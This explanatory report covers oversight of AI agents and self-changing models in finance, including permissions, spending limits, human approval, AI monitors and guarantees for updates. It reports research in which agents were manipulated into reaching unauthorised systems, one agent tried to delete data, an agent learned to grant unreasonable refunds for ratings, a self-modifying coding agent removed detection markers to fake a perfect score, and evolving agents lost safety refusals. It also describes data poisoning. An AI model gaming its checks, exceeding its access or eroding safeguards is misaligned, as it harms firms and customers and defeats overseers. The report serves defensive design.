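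Critics worry about what the agencies have removed. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must now work out many of the problems of AI, especially agents, for themselves. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported that state attorneys general have urged Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies on agentic AI. The exclusion is hard to defend as a permanent arrangement, because it leaves the least predictable systems with the least specific guidance. It makes more sense as a temporary one, since detailed rules written in April might have been out of date by December. But that defence depends on the agencies following up, and the request for information was meant to be the first step.

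The lack of enforceable standards is less of a change than it seems, because the agencies had already adopted rules in 2021 under which examiners may not criticise a bank simply for departing from guidance. Banks' greater freedom to decide which models matter is probably more important. A bank saves money whenever it rates a model as immaterial, so the benefits of the new approach depend on someone checking those ratings. The bank's validators can do so if they have enough influence. Outside the bank, the job falls to supervisors, who may find it harder to press a bank that disagrees. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has called on regulators to scrap other recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

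## How do firms limit and oversee AI agents that act on their own?

Firms mostly control an agent through the systems it has to use. They restrict what the agent can reach, cap how much it can spend, require a person's approval for riskier actions and keep a way to stop it. Limits enforced by separate software are the most dependable, because they work even when nobody has predicted what the agent will do. Human approval is less dependable, since people tend to check less carefully when a machine is usually right.

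Suppose a home insurer uses an agent to pay builders for repairs that its claims staff have approved. A roofing company sends an invoice for £18,400, and the agent prepares a payment instruction. The example is invented, but most of its controls appear in the Financial Stability Board's June draft or in long-standing rules for trading firms.

### Permissions

The agent has its own login, so the insurer can tell its actions from those of employees. The login lets it read the claim file and create payment instructions for builders on an approved list. It can't add a builder to the list or change a builder's account number. If the roofer's invoice lists a new account, the agent has to refer it to an employee, who phones the roofer.

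Security specialists call this the principle of least privilege, which gives each user only the access the task requires. The Financial Stability Board applies it to agents and to any sub-agents they direct. Its draft also describes permissions that change with the context. For example, the insurer could let the login open a claim file only while the repair is under way.

DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI*, a 2026 research paper from Dubai's financial regulator, distinguishes an agent's capability, its access and its intended authority. If an insurer tells an agent to read only repair invoices but gives it a login that opens every customer's file, the agent has more access than authority. The other files are then protected only if the agent follows its instructions. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that testers at one large life insurer could manipulate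 agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and that one agent tried to delete data files. Such an attempt does little harm if the agent's login doesn't allow it to delete anything.

### Limits on value

The instruction next goes to the insurer's payment service, which is separate from the agent. The service rejects any single payment above £25,000 and stops paying once the agent's total for the day reaches £200,000. The roofer's £18,400 is within the single-payment limit, and it passes the daily limit unless the agent has already reached it.

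The daily limit caps how much the insurer can lose in a day if the agent keeps sending wrong payments. Suppose the agent can send payments of up to £10,000 without approval, and a fault makes it send 40 wrong ones an hour. If nobody notices for two hours, the insurer could lose £800,000 with only a limit on each payment, but no more than £200,000 with the daily limit. The insurer can work out this maximum without knowing what the fault will be. The disadvantage is that after a big storm, the agent may reach the limit by noon and leave honest builders waiting for payment.

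Trading firms have had to use similar limits for years. In the United States, a rule the SEC adopted in 2010 requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose size or price suggests a mistake. European Union rules that took effect in 2018 require caps on the value and volume of each order and on the number of messages an algorithm sends. They also require price collars, which reject orders too far from the market price.

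A limit has to be connected to something that can stop an order, as the broker Knight Capital's losses in 2012 showed. Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight servers, and obsolete code on the eighth began sending orders by mistake. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost over $460 million. The SEC found that the account holding the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but that Knight had not linked the account to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure.

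Limits that a person can dismiss are weaker than those that block an order automatically. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order for $444 billion. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. For the rest, a pop-up window listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader dismissed it. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and British regulators later fined the bank about £62 million. The accident did not involve a learned system, but an AI agent's orders would pass through the same kinds of control.

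### Human approval

The insurer requires approval for payments above £10,000, so the roofer's payment waits for a claims manager. The manager should see the invoice and the agreed estimate as well as the agent's summary, because the summary may leave out an important detail. The approval should cover only this amount and this account, and the payment service should check that the payment matches both. A check like this would have stopped the unapproved payments in Rupawalla's simulated banks.

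A value threshold is easy to enforce but is a crude measure of risk. Paying £9,000 to a builder who changed account details yesterday may be riskier than paying £18,400 to a roofer the insurer has used for ten years. The insurer could also require approval for changed account details, first payments to a builder and invoices well above the estimate. For larger sums, the Financial Stability Board's draft mentions dual authorisation, meaning approval by two people. It also mentions keeping agents out of payment systems, so that a person makes each payment.

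### Logging and monitoring

The manager approves, and the payment service sends the money. The insurer's systems record which files the agent opened, which tools it used, what it wrote about its reasons, who approved the payment and the outcome. The draft suggests also recording what the agent counted as success. If the agent logged "invoice settled" when it had paid only a deposit, the mismatch would help an investigator. The record of files and tools is more reliable evidence than the written reasons, which may be incomplete. The insurer should also store the log where the agent can't edit it.

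Monitoring software looks for patterns that no single payment would reveal. For example, an agent that pays repair claims might pay 14 roofers in an hour when it usually pays three, perhaps because of a storm or a fault. The Financial Stability Board focuses particularly on agents that open more records than their task requires. If the agent starts reading the files of customers with no repair claim, someone should find out why, even if it has not yet done any damage.

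### Stopping the agent and carrying on without it

Suppose an alert shows that the agent has been paying some invoices twice, and a supervisor uses the kill switch. A well-designed switch cancels the agent's login and makes the payment service refuse its instructions, so that stopping the agent doesn't depend on its cooperation. A milder response would be to lower the approval threshold from £10,000 to zero, so that the agent keeps preparing payments but a person approves each one.

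A kill switch does not recover money that has already been sent. British instant payments usually arrive within seconds, and the sender's bank can't simply reverse them. In trading, European rules require a firm to be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once, on every exchange, but completed trades normally stand. For this reason, monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

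Stopping an agent also leaves some work half done. If the insurer has 12 payments in progress, staff have to find out which ones went through before paying anyone by hand, or they may repeat the agent's mistake. The DFSA's paper treats completing unfinished work and reconciling the results as part of recovery.

A firm that has never used its kill switch can't be sure that it works, or that staff would use it in time. At Knight, engineers tried to repair the software while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the losses worse. Stephen T, an individual respondent to the Financial Stability Board's consultation, noted that, according to the draft, overriding an agent's actions "can be difficult or impossible". He therefore asked for tested deactivation, which would let examiners check the kill switch.

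After the agent stops, people have to do its work. If it handles 300 payments a day and each would take an employee six minutes, the insurer needs 30 hours of work a day, or about four people. Those people also need to remember how to process the payments. DIGIT reports that the Financial Stability Board counts the loss of staff skills among the risks of AI. To keep staff in practice while the agent is running, the insurer could have them handle 15 of the 300 payments every day, which would take an hour and a half.

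### The Financial Stability Board's guidance and the response to it

Most of these controls were already in the June draft. The Financial Stability Board published its final report on 15 October 2026, after a consultation. The Express Tribune reported that the Board had strengthened its advice on agents because of the feedback, firms' growing interest in agents and the distinct risks that agents bring.

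| Subject | June draft | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| When an agent needs approval | Suggests approval for high-risk actions and for payments above a set value | Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers |
| Higher-risk uses | Oversight should suit the risk and autonomy of each use | Calls for more intensive human oversight |
| Agents as staff | Adapt personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees" | Drops this advice and warns that agents do not reason like humans |
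| Legal status | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The final text's treatment of approval differs from the draft's only in emphasis, since the draft had already included approval in a long list of possible steps. A firm that follows the final text has to decide in advance which conditions will make an agent stop and ask for approval.

Dropping the comparison with employees was sensible, because personnel controls assume that a person works at human speed, fears dismissal and hesitates over a strange instruction. An agent may do none of these things, and a firm that runs 300 copies of it can get the same mistake 300 times. Some personnel practices are still useful, such as giving each agent its own identity and a named supervisor.

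The Global Financial Markets Association, or GFMA (2026), an industry body, had asked the Board to keep the final report principles-based, proportionate and neutral between technologies, and not to turn examples of good practice into prescriptive requirements. This is a reasonable request, because a £10,000 threshold that suits a home insurer would be far too low for a bank that moves billions. But flexibility makes it harder to tell whether a firm has done enough. A regulator can more easily check whether a firm tested its kill switch in the past year than whether its oversight is "appropriate".

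Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *AI in financial services* on 19 October 2026, giving examples of good practice and areas for improvement. The examples come from the FCA's contact with industry, its supervision and its AI Lab, where firms can test systems. They are meant to help firms apply existing rules to AI, according to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026).

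In late November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulator is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. The regulator also wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers, according to O’Hanlon (2026) in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*.

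### Whether human review works

All this guidance relies to some extent on people noticing when an agent is wrong. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine too much "automation bias", and have studied it since long before AI agents existed.

In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had 80 students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Half had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though it was contradicted by other instruments that they knew were fully reliable.

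Experience helps people catch an AI system's mistakes, but only to a limited extent. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group was right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group was right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong.

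As AI agents make fewer errors, the people who review their work may become more likely to miss the errors that remain. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Suppose a claims manager reviews 30 of an agent's payments a day and one in 1,000 is wrong. The manager will see a wrong payment about once every 33 working days, after approving roughly 1,000 correct ones.

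The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of software that flagged mismatches between treatments and diagnoses. The software followed a list and was not an agent. ProPublica reported that the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, which is too short to read a patient's file. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account and said that the process covered routine, low-cost procedures and helped to pay doctors faster.

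Some evidence on human oversight is more encouraging. In a 2020 paper, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied staff on an American child-protection hotline where a technical fault had sometimes made the risk-scoring software show wrong scores. They found that staff were less likely to follow a wrong score than a correct one, even when overriding it required a supervisor's permission. These workers had their own information from the calls and case records, which a reviewer who sees only what the agent presents would lack.

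Even a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of payments if 999 in 1,000 are correct, so a high approval rate does not prove that a reviewer is careless. To test how well the manager checks payments, the insurer could add incorrect ones to the queue, block the money from leaving, and count how many the manager catches. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures. If the manager caught 35 of 50 planted errors, the insurer would know that approval stops about 70% of such mistakes and could set its limits accordingly.

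Even an attentive reviewer who spends five minutes on each payment needs two and a half hours a day for 30 reviews. If the insurer's agents grew to handle 100 times as many payments, the same threshold would produce 3,000 reviews a day and require about 33 full-time reviewers. In trading, people can't approve each order because orders can come too fast. Knight's server made nearly 1,500 trades a second. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reported that the June draft warned that agents could stray from a firm's intentions without staff knowing or being able to step in quickly.

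Officials have begun to say that keeping a person in the loop is not enough. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board considered overall accountability more important. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* describes the "autonomy spectrum" in the FCA's Mills Review, which similarly expects people to move gradually from doing tasks themselves to setting boundaries, granting permissions and overseeing results. The experiments support requiring human approval only for a few consequential actions and giving the reviewer enough time and independent information to refuse.

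### Using AI to monitor AI

As firms use more agents, AI may need to do some of the monitoring of them, with people responding to its alerts, according to the Financial Stability Board's draft. The need will grow if agents work for longer without a break. JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, has spoken of deploying agents that run for hours, but said that longer-running ones were not ready for corporate use because of security concerns, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

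Some of the best public data on overseeing AI agents comes from software development. In March 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Anthropic worried that users had stopped reading the requests, and built a monitor, also based on a language model, to decide which actions to block. In Anthropic's tests the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

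Suppose a monitor for payments had the same error rates, and 30 of a firm's 30,000 daily payments were wrong. The monitor would catch about 25 of them and raise about 120 false alarms. A small team could check those 145 alerts, whereas nobody could properly check all 30,000 payments. But people who checked only the alerts would never see the five wrong payments it missed. If they also checked a random 1% of the payments the monitor had passed, they would find one missed error about every 20 days. That would be too slow to prevent losses but would show whether the monitor was getting worse.

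A monitor built on the same model as the agent may have the same weaknesses, so a misleading sentence in an invoice could lead both to the same mistake. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that language models tended to rate their own writing above other text that human judges considered equally good. A firm can reduce this risk by using a different model as the monitor and giving it the original documents. It also makes sense to enforce hard limits with ordinary software. A program that stops payments at £200,000 a day can't detect a dishonest invoice, but it will apply the limit regardless of the invoice's wording.

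### The Binance theft

Outsiders can also break in through an AI tool. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

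People disagree about how much the AI mattered. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that Binance's own AI tool was the only new element, since the other steps needed no AI. How much the tool mattered depends partly on whether it gave the thieves more access than any one employee's stolen login would have.

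In either case, a firm has to assume that an outsider might one day control an internal tool. The home insurer has to ask what a thief could do with the agent's login. Under the limits above, the thief could pay only builders on the approved list, and no more than £200,000 a day.

### Who answers for an agent's mistake

An AI agent can't be fined or dismissed, so the law has to hold someone else responsible. In Britain, the FCA says that when a firm uses agents, its obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

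The rules for individuals come from the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and covered most other financial firms by the end of 2019. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement in a manager's area, regulators can penalise that manager, but only if they show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. At the home insurer, the executive in charge of claims could therefore be liable for the agent's payments without having seen any of them.

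A manager who accepts an AI supplier's word that an agent is safe could face the kind of criticism that Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, faced. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that a sister company had built, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined Abarca £81,620 for not making sure that TSB got enough assurance about whether this supplier was ready.

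It is less clear what counts as a reasonable step when nobody can predict everything an agent will do. A manager can foresee that an agent will make some wrong payments, but is unlikely to foresee which ones. Regulators can therefore ask whether the firm set limits, tested the kill switch and measured how well its reviewers caught errors. The Mills Review leaves unchanged both the regime and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to work towards good outcomes for retail customers. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expects the FCA to clarify how both apply to autonomous AI.

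Holding senior managers responsible also makes it harder to blame the nearest employee. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone blamed for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. The claims manager who approves 30 payments a day is in this position. If the insurer gives that manager two minutes per payment and only the agent's summary to read, most of the fault lies with whoever designed the job. The insurer may try to recover its losses from the agent's supplier if the contract allows, but it still has to put things right for the customer.

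## What can go wrong when a deployed system changes itself, and what can be guaranteed?

A fixed model becomes less accurate as customers and criminals change their behaviour, so firms have good reason to let their models change too. But a system that changes itself can learn from misleading data, lose skills, or raise its score without doing its job better. Some mathematical guarantees exist, but most rest on assumptions that seldom hold in finance. The most dependable guarantees limit what a system can do, whatever it has learned.

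### How fast a fixed model decays

Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, estimated how much accuracy is lost when a model is never updated, using loan records from the American platform LendingClub. Each test ran through 50,000 loans, with a change in conditions halfway. After the change, a model that had never been updated predicted defaults correctly 48.9% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A model retrained on a fixed schedule scored 70.4%, and one that learned from every loan scored 71.5%. Scheduled retraining therefore gave most of the benefit, and continuous learning added about one percentage point.

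Real lenders would probably see a smaller difference. Dasari added artificial drift to the real loans, used a simple linear model and assumed that each loan's outcome was known at once. In practice, lenders and payment companies wait months to learn outcomes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the delay for some of Stripe's fraud signals at 120 days or more. A model that learned from this week's payments would mistake many unreported frauds for honest payments.

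Other evidence suggests that credit models can decay slowly. *Credit Scores* (2024) tracked how well a conventional credit score separated good borrowers from bad ones, on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect separation). This measure fell from above 0.70 to about 0.69 after the Great Recession, then recovered to 0.72. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), models ranked later borrowers just as accurately as earlier ones, but their estimated probabilities of default became less accurate. Recalibrating the probabilities may be enough to fix that.

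The results for fraud are mixed. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, trained a detector to flag unusual card payments without labels showing which were fraudulent. Over four periods, its F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retrained detectors did somewhat better but also declined. A different model, trained on labelled frauds from the same data, showed no significant decline. How fast performance declines evidently depends on the model as well as on criminals' behaviour, so a firm has to measure it for its own systems.

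Fraudsters also study the systems they face. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to decide which orders to pass and which to send to an investigator, based on each order's price and fraud score. Fraudsters who probe the system tend to cluster just below the threshold for investigation. FraudFox combines scores from several fraud models and changes each model's weight as outcomes arrive, without human intervention. It learns most from orders near the threshold and gradually discounts old patterns. Butler and colleagues, who work at Amazon, report a visible reduction in losses.

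### Mistakes about applicants the lender refused

A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so retraining may not correct its mistakes about them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proved that retraining only on accepted applicants can move a model as far from the right answer as its settings allow.

The proof uses a simple example with two types of applicant, all of whom would repay. The model starts with a slight preference for the type that makes up 10% of applicants, so the lender accepts only that type. Retraining on accurate records of their repayments then strengthens the preference, because a stronger preference fits those records better. If the model's single weight is capped at 4, it rises to 4, and the model gives the other 90% of applicants a 98% chance of default.

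The borrowers a lender accepts can differ greatly from its applicants as a whole. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these random loans, 66% defaulted, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo approved in the normal way. If the data are complete, selection alone can't explain the whole gap. Monedo accepted 69% of the other applicants in the data, so even if everyone it refused had defaulted, the overall rate would have been only 58%. The data probably leave out many refusals, or the random loans differed in some other way.

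The same bias affects the update gate, the test that a new version must pass. If the lender tests a new model only on accepted applicants, the model will look more accurate than it would be on everyone who applies. Kozodoi and colleagues found that guessing how refused applicants would have behaved improved the models only modestly. Accounting for those applicants when testing a model helped more, raising estimated profit by about 8% when the lender used the results to decide how many applicants to accept.

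### Data planted by attackers

An attacker can change a model that learns continuously by behaving well for a while. Suppose a simple online-learning fraud model, with a learning rate of 0.01, gives purchases from a gift-card shop a 30% chance of fraud. A gang opens accounts, buys small gift cards there and pays for them. Each purchase lowers the shop's weight by at most 0.003, too little to set off an alarm. Provided that reports of fraud at the shop don't push the risk estimate back up, it falls to 10% after about 800 purchases, or nine a day for three months, and the gang then switches to stolen cards.

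Experiments suggest that corrupted training data can make a model much worse at its task. In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025), a model caught 88% of fraudulent insurance claims before an attack on its training data and 47% after it. A survey, *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), reports that the attack changed only 5% of the labels.

Such a large effect from so few changes is plausible when fraud is rare. Suppose 500 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent and an attacker reverses 5% of all labels at random. This marks 475 honest claims as fraud and 25 frauds as honest. Half of the 950 claims now labelled as fraud are honest, so the model learns a badly distorted picture of fraud.

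An attacker can also work slowly. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021) describes attacks that make many small changes to a model, keeping its measured accuracy within a tolerated range, so that a later batch of poisoned data does more harm. A firm can reduce the danger by limiting how far data from new accounts can move any weight in a day, or by withholding that data from training until the accounts have a longer history. Both measures also slow the model's response to real fraud.

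### New learning that erases old skills

A neural network stores what it has learned in one shared set of weights, so training it on new cases can make it worse at old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Simpler models can forget too. In Dasari's test on LendingClub loans, the model that learned from every loan scored 71.5%, but only 70.2% when it was also retrained on a schedule, because each retraining used only a small set of recent loans.

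Some systems, such as FraudFox, deliberately forget because old fraud patterns can mislead a model. But old patterns can return. If a system reduces the weight of every past case by 1% a day, a case from a year ago counts for 2.6% as much as a new one. A scam that appears every December would then be almost new to the model each time. One remedy is to keep a permanent collection of old cases and test every update on it.

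Language models that train themselves have the same problem. In 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) introduced SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models). A SEAL model writes its own training material, trains on it, and learns to write material that improves its results. PYMNTS's *MIT Pushes AI Toward Self-Learning With SEAL Framework* reports that SEAL reached about 72% accuracy on new tasks, compared with 20% for standard fine-tuning.

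For the tasks, the researchers chose a small set of visual puzzles because a small model could solve them with suitable training. They found that the model got worse at earlier tasks as its updates accumulated. PYMNTS suggests that a method like SEAL could help credit and compliance models adapt faster. A bank would first need to check that learning this month's lending policy had not made the model worse at applying older rules that were still in force.

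### Harmful updates that pass the test

Even a good update gate will eventually pass a harmful update if the system proposes enough changes. Suppose a fraud model produces one update a week, every update is harmful, and the gate wrongly passes a harmful update 5% of the time. The chance that it stops all 52 in a year is 0.95^52, or about 7%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 93%.

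Most updates are presumably not harmful. If five of the 52 were harmful, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 23%. To keep the chance below 5% even if all 52 were harmful, the gate would have to pass no more than about one harmful update in 1,000. The bank could meet that limit by requiring a larger improvement, but it would then reject more good updates unless it tested each one on more cases.

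These figures assume that each test is independent. If the bank keeps using the same test cases, it may select updates that happen to suit those cases. Suppose 20 candidate models are all 90% accurate, and the bank tests each on the same 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, the highest scorer will appear about 1.8 percentage points more accurate than it is. The bank can correct for this by testing the chosen candidate again on fresh cases.

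A gate can also miss a slow decline. If it compares each update only with the previous version and allows a loss of 0.2 percentage points, the model could lose about ten points in a year without failing a test. Also comparing each update with a fixed older version would reveal the decline.

A harmful update may do little damage if the bank notices it quickly and returns to the earlier version. This is easier when the fault is obvious, such as a sudden rise in blocked payments, than when a credit model makes mistakes that take a year to appear. By then, a system that updates weekly would have changed about 50 more times, and the bank might struggle to work out which update caused the loss.

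### Better scores without better results

An AI agent can change its behaviour by learning from its own memory. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of conversation between users and a customer-service agent that stored its past actions and the ratings it received. The agent's behaviour on test questions remained stable for 50 rounds, so a test at that point would have given no warning, but it suddenly became much worse by round 60. Between those rounds, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

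The same researchers wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and ratings. With these histories in memory, several leading models of 2025 chose the kind of action that had been rated highly, against the real interests of the user or the firm, in more than 60% of cases. Without them, none did so in any case. This shows that a memory file alone can change an agent's behaviour substantially, but the 60% does not estimate how often this would happen in a bank, because the researchers designed the histories to elicit such choices. An instruction to treat memories as references, not rules, reduced the average rate of harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4%.

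An agent can directly improve its score by rewriting its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a coding agent that proposes changes to its own program, tests the new versions and keeps an archive of them to build on. Its success rate on a standard set of software problems rose from 20% to 50%, while the underlying language model stayed the same.

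In a separate test, the researchers asked it to stop falsely reporting that it had used its software tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the checking program used to detect false reports. A trading system that could rewrite its own risk calculation might similarly meet its risk limit by changing how it measured risk. To prevent this, the firm would have to keep the goal, the score and the scoring code outside the part the system can change.

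A system's score can also mislead when it comes from human reviewers. *SHERLOCK* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that investigates suspicious cases at the Chinese online retailer JD.com. Experts review its conclusions, and their corrections become training data. Retraining starts automatically if the share of conclusions they accept over seven days trends downwards and falls 5% below its earlier stable level. During a 90-day trial, the acceptance rate fell on two occasions as fraudsters changed tactics, and recovered after retraining both times. It started at 82% and eventually reached 87%.

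This is some of the best evidence that a live system can adapt to new kinds of fraud. But experts spent an average of 3.13 minutes reviewing each case, compared with 15.24 minutes under the older system, so they may also have been checking less carefully. If so, the higher acceptance would partly reflect trust in the model rather than accuracy. JD.com could test this by having experts investigate a random sample of cases without seeing the model's conclusions.

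### Safety lost during self-improvement

Shao and colleagues also measured whether agents that improve at their main task still refuse harmful requests. One coding agent wrote down lessons from past work and used them on later tasks. Another system automatically reorganised the steps it used to produce code. The table shows how both responded to requests for harmful code.

| What changed | Response | Before | After | After a warning in the instructions |
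|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Produced the harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Produced the harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Nobody had trained either system to be less safe. The reorganised workflow generated three answers and tended to pick the most detailed one, which was often the most dangerous when the request was harmful. Warnings helped in both cases but did not restore the original behaviour.

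Agents that retrained their own weights had similar problems. One agent that operates a computer refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before it trained itself, but did neither afterwards. Extra safety training raised another self-trained model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

The models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones may be less affected. None of the experiments used a bank's agent, and the tests of harmful code are weak evidence of how often a payments agent would break its rules. But the experiments show that a bank can't assume an agent is safe after a change just because it was safe before. The bank would need to repeat its safety tests after each change, including changes to the agent's memory.

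### What online learning guarantees

The oldest guarantees apply to models that correct their weights after each outcome. They limit the model's regret, which is the difference between its total loss and that of the best fixed model, chosen with hindsight:

regret after *T* days = total loss of the learning model − total loss of the best fixed model

A standard result, based on work by Martin Zinkevich in 2003, applies to online gradient descent. This is the general form of the weight correction in the gift-card example, and *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) studies it as a target for attackers. With a suitable learning rate, it guarantees that

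regret ≤ *D* × *G* × √*T*

*D* is the greatest distance between any two allowed settings of the weights, and *G* is the most that one unit of change in the weights can alter a day's loss. On any single day, the learning model's loss can therefore exceed that of the best fixed model by at most *D* × *G*.

Suppose this maximum is £1 million. Over 400 days, the regret can't exceed £1 million × √400, or £20 million, an average of £50,000 a day. Over 1,600 days the limit only doubles, to £40 million, so the limit on the daily average falls to £25,000. The guarantee holds even if fraudsters choose the worst possible sequence of payments.

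But the guarantee limits only the total extra loss. The model could match the best fixed model on 380 days and lose an extra £1 million on each of the other 20, all in the same month. That would satisfy the guarantee but might still ruin a small payment company.

A fixed model is also a weak benchmark when conditions change. If the best fixed model would have lost £300 million to fraud, the guarantee allows a loss of £320 million. Other bounds compare the learner with a model that changes over time, but they get weaker the more that model has to change.

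The result also requires the loss to be convex, which means roughly bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where the learner could get stuck. This is true of logistic regression but not of neural networks. The basic method also requires the outcome of every case, but a lender doesn't observe outcomes for the applicants it refuses.

### Changing only after a proof

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter approach in 2003. His Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of itself. It starts with a formal description of its code, hardware, surroundings and goal. One part works on the current task while another searches systematically for proofs that a change is worthwhile. The machine makes a change only when it has proved that doing so now would achieve more of its goal, on average, than continuing to search. Because this comparison accounts for better changes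 it might find later, each change is the best choice, provided the formal description is correct.

That condition would be very hard to meet in finance. To prove that a new fraud model will lose less money, the machine would need a formal statement of how fraudsters will behave next month. If that statement is wrong, the change can be harmful even if the proof is valid. Kurt Gödel also showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine might never make some useful changes because it can't prove they are useful. The search for proofs could also take far too long. The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after Schmidhuber's design but uses tests instead of proofs.

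*Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems* (Bukatin, 2024) argues that proofs are useful but can't give absolute guarantees, partly because people can make mistakes when describing or checking the system. The essay recommends gradual changes, such as installing new code in only a few copies of a system at first and keeping some older copies running unchanged. A bank could combine this with narrower proofs. For example, it could require a proof that new trading code always checks the loss limit before sending an order, which can be proved without predicting the market.

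### The two-gate rule

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, propose a rule that relies on tests instead of proofs. A system may accept a change only if it passes two gates. One requires a clear improvement on validation data, which are cases the system did not train on:

new loss ≤ old loss − (2ε + τ)

Here τ is the real improvement the rule requires. Because of chance in the test, each version's measured loss may differ from its true loss by up to ε, so the rule subtracts ε twice.

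The other gate limits the system's capacity, which is roughly how many different patterns it could fit. Too much capacity makes a model prone to overfitting. The formal measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which the family of models can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. This limit may rise as the system collects more training data.

With both gates in place, it is highly probable that every accepted change reduces the true loss by at least τ. This also limits how many changes the system can accept. If the loss starts at 0.30 and cannot fall below 0.20, and τ is 0.01, the limit is ten.

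The rule also solves the problem of repeated testing, but only if the firm fixes the cap and the margins before looking at the validation data. The allowance ε covers every model under the cap at once, so the system can test any number of changes on the same cases without increasing the overall chance of error.

In a simulation, a learner that kept adding capacity ended with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for one that followed the rule. Wang and colleagues suggest simple proxies for capacity, such as the number of parameters in a model, the size of an agent's document store or the number of tools it has built. By this standard, an agent's growing memory file also needs a limit.

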